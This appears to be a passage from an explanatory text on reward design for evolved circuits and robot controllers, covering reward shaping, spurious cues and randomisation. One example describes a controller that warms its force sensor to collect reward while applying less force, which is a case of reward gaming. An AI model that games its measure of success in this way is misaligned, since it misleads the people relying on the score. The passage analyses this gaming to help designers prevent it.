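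A score can also be too strict. In experiments before the tone discriminator, Thompson scored only whether the output was above or below the logic threshold, and evolution failed because small improvements did not raise the score, so selection could not favor them. Layzell added the reward for amplitude to the radio's score for a similar reason. He could have rewarded amplitude until the first oscillators appeared, then dropped the reward and scored the whole population again. He could also have ignored the frequency of any signal below 100 millivolts, the level he required of a real oscillator, which would have left the 50-millivolt radios with almost no score.

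Reinforcement learning has a tidier way to give early guidance. Let Φ be some measure of progress, such as how close the hand is to a bin, and add at each step

γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole trial these payments cancel, apart from those at the two ends. If Φ is zero at the end of every trial, the discounted total is −Φ(starting state), whatever the robot did in between. Hence the payments can guide a beginner without changing which controller is best. A plain bonus for being near a bin would instead reward a robot for hovering there.

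On a physical robot, the instrument that measures the reward may also respond to side effects of the controller's actions. Suppose an arm is rewarded when its force sensor reads 50 newtons, and the sensor reads 2 newtons too high when warm. A controller that warms the sensor by working the motors hard between parts will get the reward while applying only 48 newtons. Randomising the controller's inputs won't stop training from rewarding this behaviour. The designer should score the work with a separate instrument, such as a gauge that measures how far the part has gone into the fixture.

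### What indifference costs

Ignoring a reliable cue lowers performance wherever the cue holds. For the arm with a good camera, ignoring the vibration loses 1.4 percentage points in those conditions, but avoids a loss of 40 points in a room where the cue is reversed and 19 in a room without the feeder. Ignoring it is therefore better on average if more than about one reach in 30 happens in a reversed room, or one in 15 in a room without the feeder. An arm that will always work beside the same feeder may do better using the cue. Without the camera, an arm that ignored the vibration could only guess, so it needs another sensor more than different training.

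Removing unwanted information can also remove useful information. If the designer randomises joint torques heavily to hide the effects of heat, the controller may no longer detect a light touch. The temperature drift in a force reading might also have helped the controller detect that a motor was close to overheating. If a quantity such as temperature matters for the task, it is usually better to declare it and measure it properly.

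NASA Tech Briefs (2004) describes a different approach to harsh conditions, in which a spacecraft's circuits redesign themselves during operation. This could keep electronics working at temperatures that no fixed design survives. It would also make much of an earlier inspection out of date, since a circuit that keeps evolving in service can start using a new channel after testing.

The harm from conditions that nobody thought to vary is the hardest to estimate. Choosing the feeder's side by coin toss does nothing about a tag reader beside it. Training in several real workplaces offers some protection, as with Thompson's chips from separate batches, because the sites differ in ways that nobody has to list. If each site places its feeder on the left or the right at random, the chance that all the feeders are on the same side is 1 in 16 for five sites and 1 in 512 for ten. But companies like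 standard layouts, and ten cells built by the same contractor from the same drawing may all have the feeder on the left.
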